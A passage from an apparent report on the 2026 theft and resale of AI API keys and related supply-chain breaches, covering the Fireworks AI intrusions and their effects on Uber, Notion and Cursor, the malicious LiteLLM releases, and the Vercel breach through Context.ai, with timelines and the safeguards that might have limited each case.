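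Unit 42 calls the resale services "transfer stations" and says that many advertise on Chinese-language marketplaces. Customers buy credits anonymously, and the service's software chooses a working key for each request. Some operators get their keys from people who have stolen programmers' logins, and others find keys left in public code. In some of the cases Unit 42 handled, an exposed key was in use at a transfer station within minutes, and the charges reached nearly $1 million before the victim stopped them. Many buyers are programmers who want cheap access, and they risk having the operator search their prompts for passwords.

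Criminals also sell stolen login sessions, which can expose personal data as well as leave victims with a bill. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* examined stolen data that included thousands of login tokens of one common type. Nearly 18% of these tokens contained readable personal details, such as names, phone numbers and email addresses.

Unit 42 says that victims have little chance of recovering the money, but this may depend on the provider. After thieves took customers' keys from the hosting company Railway in October 2026, AWS and Google began refunds, OpenAI reviewed claims one by one, and the gateway OpenRouter enforced its no-refund policy, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*.

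A thief can use a large amount of credit without causing a noticeable spike in spending. In March 2026, someone stole an API key from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and used an estimated $600,000 of credits over three weeks. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that a researcher's machine had been open to the internet because its login check had silently failed. The thief used about $29,000 of credits a day on average, which did not stand out because METR often runs very large experiments. METR had no way at the time to set a spending limit on the key. It also received no bill that could have alerted it to the theft, because the model's developer had donated the credits.

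### Two keys, from theft to resale

Wiz tracked two companies' keys after thieves stole them from one of the AI platforms attacked in October 2026. The table shows the counts from Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) and rates calculated from them.

| | First key | Second key |
|---|---|---|
| First test | Within 30 minutes | Within 30 minutes |
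| Start of mass use | Day 4 | Day 7 |
| Calls | About 800,000 in 30 hours | About 1.7 million in 13 hours |
| Calls per hour | 27,000 | 131,000 |
| Calls per second | 7 | 36 |
| Successful calls | About 90% | More than 1 million (at least 59%) |

In both cases, the first test was a single request from a home internet address that someone was using to try several organisations' keys at once. For the next few days, the first key received between 14 and 120 calls a day, which Wiz interprets as checks that it still worked. Use then rose to more than 5,000 times the highest of those rates. The second key, which had restrictions on its use, reappeared in what looked like a resale operation. The same version of the same program had examined both keys, which suggests that one supplier may have served more than one seller.

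Both companies had several days in which cancelling the key would have prevented almost all of the charges. But they would have had to know about the theft or notice a handful of strange requests, because a spending alert would not have gone off. Two keys are too few to show that such a delay is normal, and there was almost no delay in Unit 42's cases. Once mass use begins, there is very little time to respond. Business Standard (2026) reports that in May 2026 an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or about 1,700 a second, through a cloud account that the security company CrowdStrike investigated.

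The number of calls is a poor guide to their cost. Wiz estimated that calls made with the two keys cost more than $100,000 in total at list prices, or about four cents each. Each call in Google's case cost nearly 50 times as much, presumably because the calls were longer or went to more expensive models. A limit on spending would therefore protect a company more reliably than a limit on the number of requests.

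### What resale does to a developer's rules

Developers decide who may use their models, where, and for what, and they enforce these rules mainly through accounts. When a reseller's customer sends a request, the developer sees the account of the reseller, or of the company whose key was stolen, so it checks the identity of the account holder instead of the customer. Zhang and colleagues note that people in China, Russia and Iran can't use OpenAI's API directly. A request from one of those countries can still get through if it is sent from an account in a permitted country.

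Reselling does more harm to the enforcement of rules against misuse. Suppose someone makes 200 attempts to get a model's help with a crime. If they all came from a single account, the developer would have a good chance of noticing. A reseller that rotates its keys might spread them over 200 accounts, each also carrying many other people's ordinary requests. If the developer suspends an account, an innocent company may lose its service while the reseller moves on to the next key. An authorised reseller could check its own customers and pass on the developer's rules, but none of these studies measured whether any does.

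Resale can also hide attempts to copy a model. In distillation, a company trains its own model on a large number of another model's answers, which most developers forbid their customers to do. In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that other AI firms had copied its models through proxy accounts. Outsiders can't easily check this claim because the evidence is in Anthropic's account records. According to Techzine, Google has reported that campaigns to extract its models' abilities sometimes exceeded 100 million prompts. A single key used at the rate of Wiz's second key would take about a month to send 100 million prompts.

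Railway suspects that the keys stolen from its customers were resold for distillation, but says it has not established whether the thief ran the resale services involved. The volume of calls fits either distillation or thousands of subscribers each paying $60 a month for unlimited use. Someone would have to read the prompts to tell which, and the reseller has no reason to share them.

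## The Fireworks AI breach and the attacks of October 2026

In October 2026, thieves broke into a series of companies that store AI keys for their customers. The best-documented case is the breach of the inference provider Fireworks AI. Three of its customers later traced their own breaches to it: the ride-hailing company Uber, the document app Notion, and Cursor, a programming tool that SpaceX owns.

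Fireworks handles its customers' training data as well as their prompts. Fireworks (2026) said in July that Uber and Shopify used it to train and run custom models. To train a model, a customer must either copy its data to Fireworks or give Fireworks a key to the storage that holds it.

### Two events at Fireworks

On 6 October, Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares the notices that Fireworks and three of its customers published. According to Fireworks' first bulletin, the intruder had reached environment variables, the settings where a program looks up its passwords and keys. These variables belonged to evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs, in a limited number of customers' accounts. Some of the variables held keys that customers had stored with Fireworks. The bulletin reported no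 evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets or training data, or the requests and answers passing through the service.

The second breach began on 23 October with a security incident at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day, an intruder used that incident to enter the machines and run a program, which exposed more customer data. Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026) reports that Fireworks noticed the intrusion the same day. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the intruder gained access to tens of thousands of files.

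Different trust boundaries failed in the two events. In the first, Fireworks' own credentials let the intruder into its customers' accounts. In the second, Fireworks was the customer, and the problem started at its host. Some press reports treat the two events as one. Inc. Russia, for example, says the incident began on 23 October, but Uber dates the theft of its data to 7 October.

Uber's loss therefore belongs with the first event. Notion's and Cursor's are harder to place. Fireworks first warned Notion on 2 November, and UNN reports that Fireworks was working with both companies to limit the damage from the second attack. This favours the second event, but the late warning is weak evidence, because Fireworks was still adding to its account of the first event a week later. Cursor traces its loss to a key that Fireworks exposed. All three customers point to Fireworks, but David notes that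 no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three losses.

Fireworks attributes the activity to a criminal group that steals and sells access to language models. Driver's licence data and a tampered programming tool don't fit that motive well. The group may have taken whatever it found, or passed the keys to people with other aims. By mid-November, Fireworks had not said how anyone first obtained its internal credentials.

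### Uber and the alerts that stayed silent

On 7 October, someone used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud storage environment that Uber had built for Fireworks. Uber's alerts did not go off. Alerts for failed logins or unknown accounts don't detect a thief who logs in with a supplier's valid credentials. Uber could have limited the credentials to connections from Fireworks' computers, or set an alert for unusually large downloads, but a thief who worked from inside Fireworks' systems and copied files slowly might still have got past both.

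Fireworks may also have missed a chance to prevent the theft from Uber. It found the misuse on 6 October and began to contain it, but only warned Uber on 9 October, two days after the theft. Uber then cut its data connections. A warning on 6 October might have let Uber do so before it lost anything, though Fireworks may not have known by then which customers were in danger.

Gil's *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup* describes a notice that Uber filed with California's attorney general. According to Gil, the hackers used Fireworks' credentials to enter Uber's account at Fireworks, whereas David describes them reading storage that Uber had built. Both descriptions would be true if the account contained a key to the storage. That would also explain how Fireworks could accurately report no sign of access to customers' datasets soon after thieves had read Uber's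 files, because the files would have been stored elsewhere.

Uber determined on 13 October that the hackers had reached drivers' personal information, and dated its California notice four weeks later, on 10 November. The stolen data included names, addresses, dates of birth and driver's licence numbers. Early reports counted 7,870 people from notices in three states: 3,430 in South Carolina, 2,567 in Massachusetts and 1,873 in Rhode Island. Inc. Russia later put the total at almost 150,000 drivers.

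Uber said it had found no misuse of the data and offered the drivers free credit monitoring. Unlike a stolen key, which Uber could cancel within minutes, a driver's date of birth can't be changed. Fireworks' work on custom models may explain why it had access to a store of Uber's data, but not why that store needed to contain identifiable licence records.

### Notion and the transcripts that should not have been there

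Notion used Fireworks to run open models that answered users' questions and to categorize questions for a feature called Insights, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*. Insights shows administrators how their staff use Notion's AI assistant. The stolen files included transcripts connected with Insights, which contained both users' questions and the assistant's replies.

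*Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the breach reached fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces (the shared areas where teams keep their documents). Most of the transcripts did not identify the author or the workspace. They also left out the results the assistant had obtained from other tools, and those results might have contained passages from internal documents.

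Removing names does little to protect a user who has pasted a password into the chat. On 11 November, Notion cancelled keys to its own service that it had found in affected users' messages. It could not cancel keys that other companies had issued, so it asked users to replace those. If the thieves took the transcripts on 24 October, any Notion keys in them could have remained usable for 18 days.

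Notion says Fireworks had promised by contract not to retain its data. Fireworks says its inference services retain no data by default and that it found no impact on those services. Both statements could be true if the transcripts were stored for some other purpose, but Infobae notes that Notion's notice does not explain why Fireworks had them. Fireworks at first thought the stolen files were synthetic test data. This suggests they may have been stored with testing or development material, which a rule written for live requests might not cover.

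This looks like a policy gap, in which the two companies understood "retain" differently. One of them may have thought, for example, that it covered only the service that answers requests. It could also be a breach of contract, in which they agreed on the meaning and Fireworks failed to follow it. In either case, Notion could not tell from the assistant's answers that copies of its users' conversations were stored on a supplier's machine.

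### Cursor: from one key to thousands of developers

At Cursor, the damage continued long after the thief had finished with Fireworks. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* describes five linked events. The safeguards below are inferences from that account, since nobody can rerun the attack to test them.

1. Fireworks held an access key that Cursor had issued to it, and exposed the key to the attacker. The route was a held credential. A rule that the key worked only from Fireworks' own computers would have made a copy useless elsewhere, although an attacker inside Fireworks could still have used it.
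2. Cursor owned the storage that the key opened, which it used to share data with Fireworks. The attacker copied records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025. The key was read-only, so it prevented changes to the files but not copying. A rule to delete shared records after a few months would have removed most of them.
3. Cursor also controlled the next systems, its accounts with several online software tools. The route was another set of held credentials, which had remained in the session records. A rule to strip out credentials before sharing the records would have broken the chain here. So would credentials that expired quickly.
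4. Cursor ran the cache for its extension marketplace, a store of files ready to send to users. The attacker entered it with an internal credential found in the stolen data and planted a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. A rule to check each file against the fingerprint of its publisher's release would have rejected the copy.
5. Developers owned the computers that downloaded it. The route was a shared component, since thousands of people relied on the same marketplace. A rule to install only extensions with a valid signature from their publisher could have stopped it even after the cache had failed.

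The tampered extension was available for just over 11 hours on 29 October, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, and up to 5,000 users received it. It collected details about their computers and tried to give the attacker lasting remote access. CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* reports that a key step would have failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights. Cursor's *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, its security notice in Japanese, attributes this to a mistake in the malicious code. The attacker could therefore probably enter far fewer than 5,000 machines, but better-written code might have given access to many more.

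Credentials in the session records affected fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers, but that percentage was a poor guide to the danger, because the credentials led to archived code, customer support data and, eventually, the marketplace. The key at the start of the chain also looked harmless, since it could only read one store of old records. Like the contractor's laptop in the attack graph, it was dangerous because of what an attacker could reach from it several steps later.

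Cursor's systems failed at three of the five links. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* says that the attack started at Fireworks, but also that it involved "data we stored and shared, credentials we issued, and systems we operate". *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Cursor's explanation that the final credential came from Cursor's own internal data. A more secure supplier would have prevented this attack, but anyone else who obtained the session records could have followed the same path.

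The session records came only from users who had not switched on Privacy Mode, a setting that restricts what Cursor does with their data. Cursor says the attacker did not reach its production environment, customers' code repositories, or the updates for the Cursor app itself. Control of those updates could have exposed many more people than a single extension did.

The tampered extension carried Anthropic's name, although nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone had breached Anthropic. Developers who trusted the name had no reason to think about Fireworks, and might never have heard of it. Cursor removed the extension, closed and rebuilt the marketplace, cancelled Fireworks' key and moved its own model requests to other suppliers. Cursor detected and blocked the last malicious activity on 1 November.

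### When each customer found out

Fireworks' three customers learned of the danger at very different times. The table combines dates from David, Infobae, Gil and Inc. Russia.

| | Uber | Notion | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dated harm | 7 October, theft of driver data | Date of theft unclear | 29 October, tampered extension |
| Warning from Fireworks | 9 October | 2 November | No date in David's timeline |
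| Customer cut its connection | 9 October | 3 November | No date in David's timeline |
| Customer told its own users | Notice dated 10 November | 9 November | 30 October |

Uber heard three days after Fireworks had found the first misuse. Notion heard 27 days after that discovery, which was nine days after the second event. If Notion's data was taken in the second event, it is fairer to compare Uber's three days with Notion's nine. Even three days is slow when keys are at risk, since thieves tried both of the keys Wiz tracked within half an hour of stealing them.

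Cursor told its users within about a day of the harm, much sooner than Uber did. The type of harm may explain this better than differences between the companies. A malicious file in a marketplace is visible, and users had to act immediately. Uber first had to work out whose records were in a large store of data, then write to people in many states.

Fireworks also reported more damage over time. In its first notice, which Infobae dates to 9 October, it mentioned keys stored in one kind of job. On 2 November, it told Notion that intruders had reached a small set of data, which early analysis identified as synthetic. On 6 November, it said that real customer data might be involved, and on 8 November it confirmed that the set included the transcripts. In a public update on 9 November, it said that the intruder had also reached customers' account and billing information and, for a limited number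 of accounts, datasets and incomplete model weights. Fireworks said that it did not store payment card numbers.

These corrections do not show that Fireworks hid anything. Investigators often begin with partial records, and Fireworks had brought in Unit 42 to examine them. But "no evidence of access" in the first bulletin meant only that nobody had found any yet. A customer that relied on that statement might have replaced its keys and left its datasets where they were.

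Notion disconnected from Fireworks and deleted its files there the morning after the first warning, when it still had reason to believe that the stolen data was fake. This could not undo the theft of files already copied, but it limited what a further intrusion could take. Disconnecting also meant that Notion had to stop offering open models through Fireworks and switch off Insights.

### The wider wave

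By Wiz's count, Fireworks was the first of at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications to disclose incidents between October and early November. Infobae reports that Wiz published an initial list of nine on 30 October. Wiz then added NVIDIA's Brev, Trigger.dev, Chainstack, kernel.sh and Blacksmith. It had also seen unconfirmed claims on social media about another platform, RunPod.

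Other breaches preceded the October attacks. *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026) describes one in May at Braintrust, whose software monitors how companies' AI applications perform. An intruder entered one of Braintrust's AWS accounts, which may have exposed the keys that customers used to reach AI models. Zeabur, which hosts customers' applications, was breached in August. The table shows how four of these companies responded.

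| Company | Date | What was at risk | Advice to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braintrust | Discovered 4 May | Stored keys for AI models | Replace the keys |
| Zeabur | Disclosed 28 August | Passwords and keys in environment variables | Replace them and check for misuse |
| OpenCode | Attack on 16 October | Users' keys for several model providers | Revoke and replace the keys |
| Northflank | Alert from Wiz on 30 October | Environment variables | Assume that all of them are compromised |

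The attack on OpenCode, an AI coding tool, targeted the part that manages users' keys. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) says that users reported unauthorised charges ranging from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000. OpenCode warned users the day after the attack and contacted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It called the incident a large-scale distillation attack but did not disclose how the thieves got in.

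The broad warning from Northflank, another hosting platform, made more work for customers than a list of stolen keys would have, because they had to replace every password in their settings, including some that the intruder may never have seen. But they did not have to wait for an investigation to reach their account. Northflank later confirmed that some users had reported unauthorised use of their AI keys.

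Zeabur's *Unauthorized Access to Project Environment Variable Data* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how one of these attacks spread. On 29 August, Zeabur said that the intruder had used a leaked administrator credential to enter a shared cluster on AWS. In its final update, on 9 September, it instead traced the attack to a flaw in an application that a customer had installed on the cluster. Both could be true if the intruder found the credential after getting in. By the later explanation, one customer's faulty application gave the intruder access to the other customers' secrets.

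The intruder used the cluster to reach Zeabur's main database. Zeabur was already retiring the service that used the cluster, but the cluster could still connect to the database. Zeabur's main systems were with a different cloud provider and behind a private network, but this connection bypassed both barriers. The intruder searched mainly for AI keys and other credentials that could be used immediately. The records showed only counting and exploration of most other sensitive data, but Zeabur said it could not rule out that the intruder had read more.

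Zeabur also promised to pay customers for unauthorised charges, and by 30 August it had verified about 63% of the claims. In Kunreuther and Heal's game, this kind of liability gives a vendor a reason to spend more on protection. But it only helps victims if the vendor can afford to pay, and Infobae reports, citing Wiz, that Zeabur decided to close because of the incident. Infobae includes the closure in its report on the October wave, but according to Zeabur's log, the breach happened in August.

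Wiz found no vulnerability common to the cases and too little evidence to attribute them all to one group, although the targets were similar. Many of the intruders sought environment variables, and several used the keys for large numbers of model requests. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) also reports that attackers were using AI tools to speed up their work. Several investigations were still under way in early November.

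A market for stolen access could produce the same pattern even if the attackers did not coordinate. If resellers will buy any working key, unconnected thieves have the same reason to attack companies that store many keys. The key-theft campaign that Amazon's decoys detected took place in almost the same weeks as the wave. Cybernews reports that Amazon attributed the campaign, with moderate confidence, to several separate groups with links to China. The groups' AI agents graded each stolen credential by whether it worked and what it gave access to. Amazon's findings do not establish who attacked Fireworks, but they show that more than one group was looking for the same kind of key at the same time.

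The count of 14 may also reflect how hard people were looking for breaches. Northflank acted after Wiz alerted it, and might otherwise have discovered its breach later or not at all. Once a few companies had announced attacks, others had good reason to search their own records. Some of the losses attributed to the attacks are even less certain. Infobae describes an alleged theft of $371,000 in cryptocurrency through keys stored at the hosting company Railway, but the claim came from an isolated social media report that nobody had independently verified.

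## Breaches through shared software and delegated logins

The thieves who attacked Fireworks broke into a company that stored other companies' keys. A firm that keeps its keys in its own gateway still depends on whoever writes the gateway software. LiteLLM, a free gateway program, lets programmers send requests to more than 100 models in a single format. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) reports that 36% of cloud environments contain it. In 2026, attackers twice published versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials from the machines they ran on.

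### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The first attack started with Trivy, a free program that checks software for known flaws. According to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026), a criminal group called TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March. LiteLLM's build system, which tests and publishes new versions, installed Trivy automatically. The malicious scanner could read the credentials stored there, including the tokens that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI, the main public catalogue of Python software. On 24 March, TeamPCP used those tokens to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM.

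*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), identifies three weaknesses that made this possible. The build system did not require a particular version of Trivy. Every step ran in the same environment, so a program that only needed to read code could also read the publishing passwords. Those passwords also stayed valid for a long time. Fixing any one of the three might have stopped the attack.

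Nobody has fully proved this explanation. BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that every run sampled from the 19 to 24 March build records had installed a clean version of Trivy. The malicious version may have arrived in another run or by another route. GitLab's *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, also attributes the compromise to a token exposed through Trivy. This adds little evidence, because BoostSecurity says that LiteLLM's maintainer was relying on the same public hypothesis as everyone else.

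The malicious versions looked for cloud credentials, database passwords, environment variables and the keys that programmers use to log in to other machines, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) adds that the malware could spread through a cluster of machines and install permanent backdoors.

The malware also had a bug that made it keep starting new copies of itself until the machine crashed, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys*. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, found the malicious code after LiteLLM crashed inside the programming tool Cursor. Without the bug, the malware could have gone on stealing passwords for much longer.

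LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Wiz puts it at almost three hours, from about 8:30 to 11:25 UTC. Whether a company was affected during that time depends on how it installed LiteLLM. The official container image was safe because it specified an exact version of each component. But programmers who didn't install LiteLLM themselves could still have received a malicious version by installing an AI agent framework that depended on it.

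### What 2,488 names in stolen data mean

In August, the security company Hudson Rock said it had obtained 153 gigabytes of data from the attack, in 433,909 files. It linked 118,829 of the files, all copied from machines that build and test software, to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Another security company, CloudSEK, counted close to 2,500 exposed organisations in about 434,000 files. The similar file counts suggest that the two datasets are copies of the same stolen collection, although Help Net Security describes them as separate. If they are copies, CloudSEK's count is a check on Hudson Rock's method and does not reveal a second group of victims.

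The security researcher Kevin Beaumont confirmed with several victims that the data was real, but CloudSEK stressed that its figure of 2,488 companies measured exposure, not confirmed breaches. A key in the archive might have expired, or its owner might have cancelled it, before anyone tried it.

The names can also be wrong. One file contained the email address of a programmer at the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the server names in it belonged to AdsWizz, a SiriusXM subsidiary. Anyone who relied on the email address would have warned the wrong company. Many other files contain passwords and keys but nothing that identifies their owner, so some organisations may have lost credentials without appearing in either count.

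CX Today's *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach* (2026) reports that the attack affected about 434,000 build pipelines. That figure matches the number of files, and a pipeline that ran many times could have left many files, so the number of affected pipelines may be lower. Hudson Rock found an average of 48 files for each domain it identified.

It is also unclear how much of the data came from LiteLLM. Hudson Rock's co-founder, Alon Gal, attributed all of it to the roughly 40 minutes when the malicious versions were available. But the security company SOCRadar reports that the wider collection of credentials began days earlier.

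Download figures from the second attack, in October, cast doubt on Gal's explanation. In that attack, programs downloaded the malicious version about 49,000 times in 101 minutes, or about 485 times a minute. At that rate, 40 minutes in March would have produced about 19,000 downloads, and even Wiz's longer period would have produced only about 85,000. Gal could still be right, because one infected machine could have sent several files and downloads may have been faster in March. But some companies in the archive may have lost their passwords through Trivy without ever installing LiteLLM.

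### A key that nobody cancelled

LiteLLM tightened its release process after the March attack. It began signing its container images and allowed only one account, tied to a laptop in its office, to publish new versions, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. On 21 October, its release system still "built, signed and published" a malicious version (LiteLLM, 2026).

The table shows how the attacker got that far. It follows LiteLLM's own analysis of 23 October, as described in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026).

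| Date | What happened | What it gave the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM's team put the master key to an experimental service in public code, noticed the mistake, but never cancelled the key | A way into the service |
| 10 October | The attacker used the key to enter the service | A GitHub token that belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's account |
| After 10 October | The attacker used the token to run code in LiteLLM's build system | The tokens of two engineers |
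| Week of the attack | LiteLLM relaxed its rule so that any two engineers could publish a release | A process that two stolen tokens could satisfy |
| 21 October | The attacker started the release with one token and approved it with the other | A malicious version with a genuine signature |

The key had been public for 136 days when the attacker used it. It gave direct access only to an experimental service, which may have made cancelling the key seem less urgent. But the service held a token with full control over all of LiteLLM's code repositories, because LiteLLM had not limited the token to the few tasks the service needed.

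LiteLLM had relaxed the publishing rule so that two engineers could send customers bug fixes every day. Requiring two people to approve a release protects against the theft of one person's account. But here the attacker could use the owner's token to steal the other two tokens, so the approvals were not independent. Separate AI vendors that run the same software have a similar weakness.

The signature did not help either, because it correctly showed that LiteLLM's release system had produced the files, but not that LiteLLM's programmers had written the code. The system had taken the code for the malicious version from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real one, BerriAI/litellm. A signature check might have stopped the tampered extension that reached Cursor's users, but this version of LiteLLM would have passed.

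The analysis of 23 October traces the owner's token to the experimental service. On the day of the attack, LiteLLM instead thought that the tokens had come from the logs of an internal copy of its software that was open to the internet. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* explains that Anthropic's Claude Code sometimes included a user's GitHub token in text that LiteLLM could log. LiteLLM has left its early account online with a note that parts of it were wrong or incomplete.

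Logs like these are still a danger. In March, shortly before the first attack, LiteLLM disclosed a bug that could write API keys to its logs in readable form. Administrators and anyone with access to a connected monitoring system could then see the keys.

### The second malicious version

The malicious version was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC on 21 October, and container images were affected from 11:46 to 14:20. The March attack had not affected users of the official image, but this time anyone whose system fetched the newest image in those hours could have received the malware. LiteLLM's paying enterprise customers were safe because they used a private catalogue.

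The 49,000 downloads are a poor measure of the number of victims, because a company's build system may download the same package many times a day, and some downloads are made by other catalogues that copy packages automatically.

The malware ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used LiteLLM. It also looked for the keys to model services that a LiteLLM gateway stores in its database. One infected gateway could therefore have exposed all its customers' keys. Researchers at the security company Socket cautioned that the code shows what the attacker wanted but does not prove that the attacker succeeded at any particular gateway.

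About four and a half hours after the data left victims' machines, Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen AWS credentials to find out which AI models they gave access to. After the March attack, the fastest tests Wiz saw came within 24 hours, according to *AI Autopsy* (Williams, 2026). Thieves may have become faster, but different people may have carried out each attack. Ankura (2026) reports that nobody has established a link between the two attacks.

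### TanStack and two devices at OpenAI

Shared software can also spread a breach to a model developer. In May 2026, an attacker used the release system of TanStack, a free software library, to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. The same campaign affected a Python package from the French model developer Mistral. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on that package advised anyone who had installed and used the malicious version to treat every secret on the machine as stolen. LiteLLM was unaffected because it sent requests to Mistral's service without the package.

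OpenAI later said that the attack had affected two employees' devices. Sharma's *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence* says OpenAI reported that the attacker had taken a limited amount of credential material from some of the company's internal code repositories. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to customer data, intellectual property or published software.

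The attacker could reach repositories through two devices because programmers' machines often have permission to open them. OpenAI cancelled credentials and login sessions, temporarily restricted how its staff could release code, and hired outside investigators. It also replaced certificates and told users of some of its Mac apps to update by 26 June, although it had found no sign that anyone had taken user data. A certificate lets a computer check who made an app, so someone with a stolen copy could pass off a malicious program as OpenAI's.

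Sharma points out that OpenAI could describe only what had happened on its own systems. A company that uses OpenAI's models might also have installed one of the 84 malicious versions directly. OpenAI would have no way of knowing, so that company would have to check its own machines.

### One employee's permission at Vercel

At least one employee at Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, had signed up for an AI office suite made by a small company, Context.ai. In March 2026, an intruder entered Context.ai's AWS environment and probably stole login tokens belonging to some of its users. One of the tokens opened the employee's Google account at Vercel.

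Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, according to a Context.ai statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool*. A Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai said that Vercel's settings appeared to have let the employee grant this access to company systems. Because Vercel had no contract with Context.ai, a security review before signing one could not have prevented this, but requiring an administrator to approve each new app could have.

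According to Vercel (2026), the intruder used the Google account to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there into an internal Vercel environment. The intruder could then read some of the environment variables that customers had stored with Vercel. A customer's database password could therefore be exposed because someone at Vercel had tried an AI product, even if the customer had never heard of that product.

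The intruder could read only the passwords stored in environment variables that customers had not marked "sensitive". Vercel encrypted all its customers' environment variables, but its systems could decrypt the unmarked ones. Encryption protects data on a stolen disk, but it does much less against an intruder who can make the company's own systems decrypt the data. A customer who knew that Vercel encrypted everything might have seen no reason to mark a variable "sensitive".

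Vercel announced the breach on 19 April and told affected customers to replace their keys immediately. A later search found a few more victims, as well as a few other customer accounts with signs of compromise that did not seem to come from this attack or Vercel's systems. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October, 180 days after its announcement.

The breach could have been much larger, because Vercel also publishes Next.js, a popular free tool for building websites. An attacker who could change Next.js might have sent malicious code to developers without Vercel accounts. An anonymous seller offered stolen Vercel data online, claiming that buyers could use it for the largest supply chain attack ever. But Vercel, working with GitHub, Microsoft and others, found no tampering in its published packages, so the claim looks like a sales pitch.

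### How the two routes compare

The table compares the LiteLLM attacks with the breach at Vercel.

| | Shared software: LiteLLM | Delegated login: Context.ai to Vercel |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 40 minutes of exposure in March by LiteLLM's count, or almost three hours by Wiz's; roughly two hours in October | Weeks between the breach at Context.ai and Vercel's announcement |
| Number of victims | 2,488 domains in the stolen data linked to the March attack; about 49,000 downloads in October | A limited subset of Vercel's customers; potentially hundreds of Context.ai users elsewhere |
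| Who could see it | Anyone who examined the package | Mainly the companies with records of the logins |
| What stopped new thefts | Public catalogues removed the malicious versions | Someone had to cancel the token and remove the intruder from Vercel |

A malicious package spreads quickly because companies have already set up their systems to install it, many of them automatically with each new version, so the attacker doesn't have to choose victims one by one. An attack through stolen tokens takes more effort for each victim, even when the intruder moves quickly. At Vercel, the intruder had to find a useful token among those stolen from Context.ai and then work through several systems. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said that the intruder moved with "surprising velocity" and suspected help from AI.

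Shared software also leaves more public evidence than delegated logins do. McMahon could examine the malicious LiteLLM without permission from its makers, and other companies could then check whether they had installed one of two numbered versions. Use of a stolen login token looks like ordinary use of an app an employee has approved. Context.ai knew in March that someone had broken in, but says it learned of the stolen tokens partly from information from Vercel. Outsiders could look for the app on their own systems only after Vercel published the app's identification number.

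The comparison rests on very few cases, and luck had a large effect on them. The March attack on LiteLLM might have lasted for weeks if the malware had not crashed people's computers. An intruder with a different employee's token might have reached only a few personal documents.

One attack can also use both routes. In October, the owner's token let LiteLLM's experimental service act for him on GitHub, which is a form of delegated access. The attacker used the token to change shared software that many other companies installed. At Cursor, a stolen key similarly led to a tampered extension on other people's computers. An organisation that counts only its direct suppliers' permissions would miss this danger.

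### Why copied keys keep working

Suppose the software firm behind the insurer's claims assistant installed the malicious LiteLLM at noon on 21 October, on a machine that held keys to twelve services. PyPI removed the package at 13:23, and the firm deleted its copy the next morning. Both steps stopped further theft, but the thief still had twelve working keys. The firm would have to get each service to cancel its key, and the services might not know that the keys had been stolen.

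Cancelling a delegated login does not invalidate passwords that an intruder has already copied. If Vercel cancelled Context.ai's access, the stolen token would no longer open the employee's Google account. But a database password copied from a customer's settings would still work, and only the customer or the company that ran the database could change it.

An attacker can also use one stolen credential to steal others. After the attacker used the owner's token to take two engineers' tokens, cancelling only the owner's would have left the other two working. LiteLLM could not safely assume that the three stolen tokens it knew about were the only ones, so it decided to cancel every token for all its internal systems and suppliers.

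The order of repairs also matters. On a machine infected in the October attack, the malware ran every time Python started, so a new key placed there before the malware was removed could also be stolen. Vercel warned its customers that stolen keys can still give access to their other systems after they delete a project. Deleting the project before replacing the keys may also make it harder to work out which ones to replace.

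Some owners do not replace stolen keys for months. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that some credentials stolen in March still worked nearly five months later. The malicious versions were available for only 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM. According to CloudSEK, quoted in CX Today, the FBI warned in July that criminals were likely to use credentials from the March attack long after the theft.

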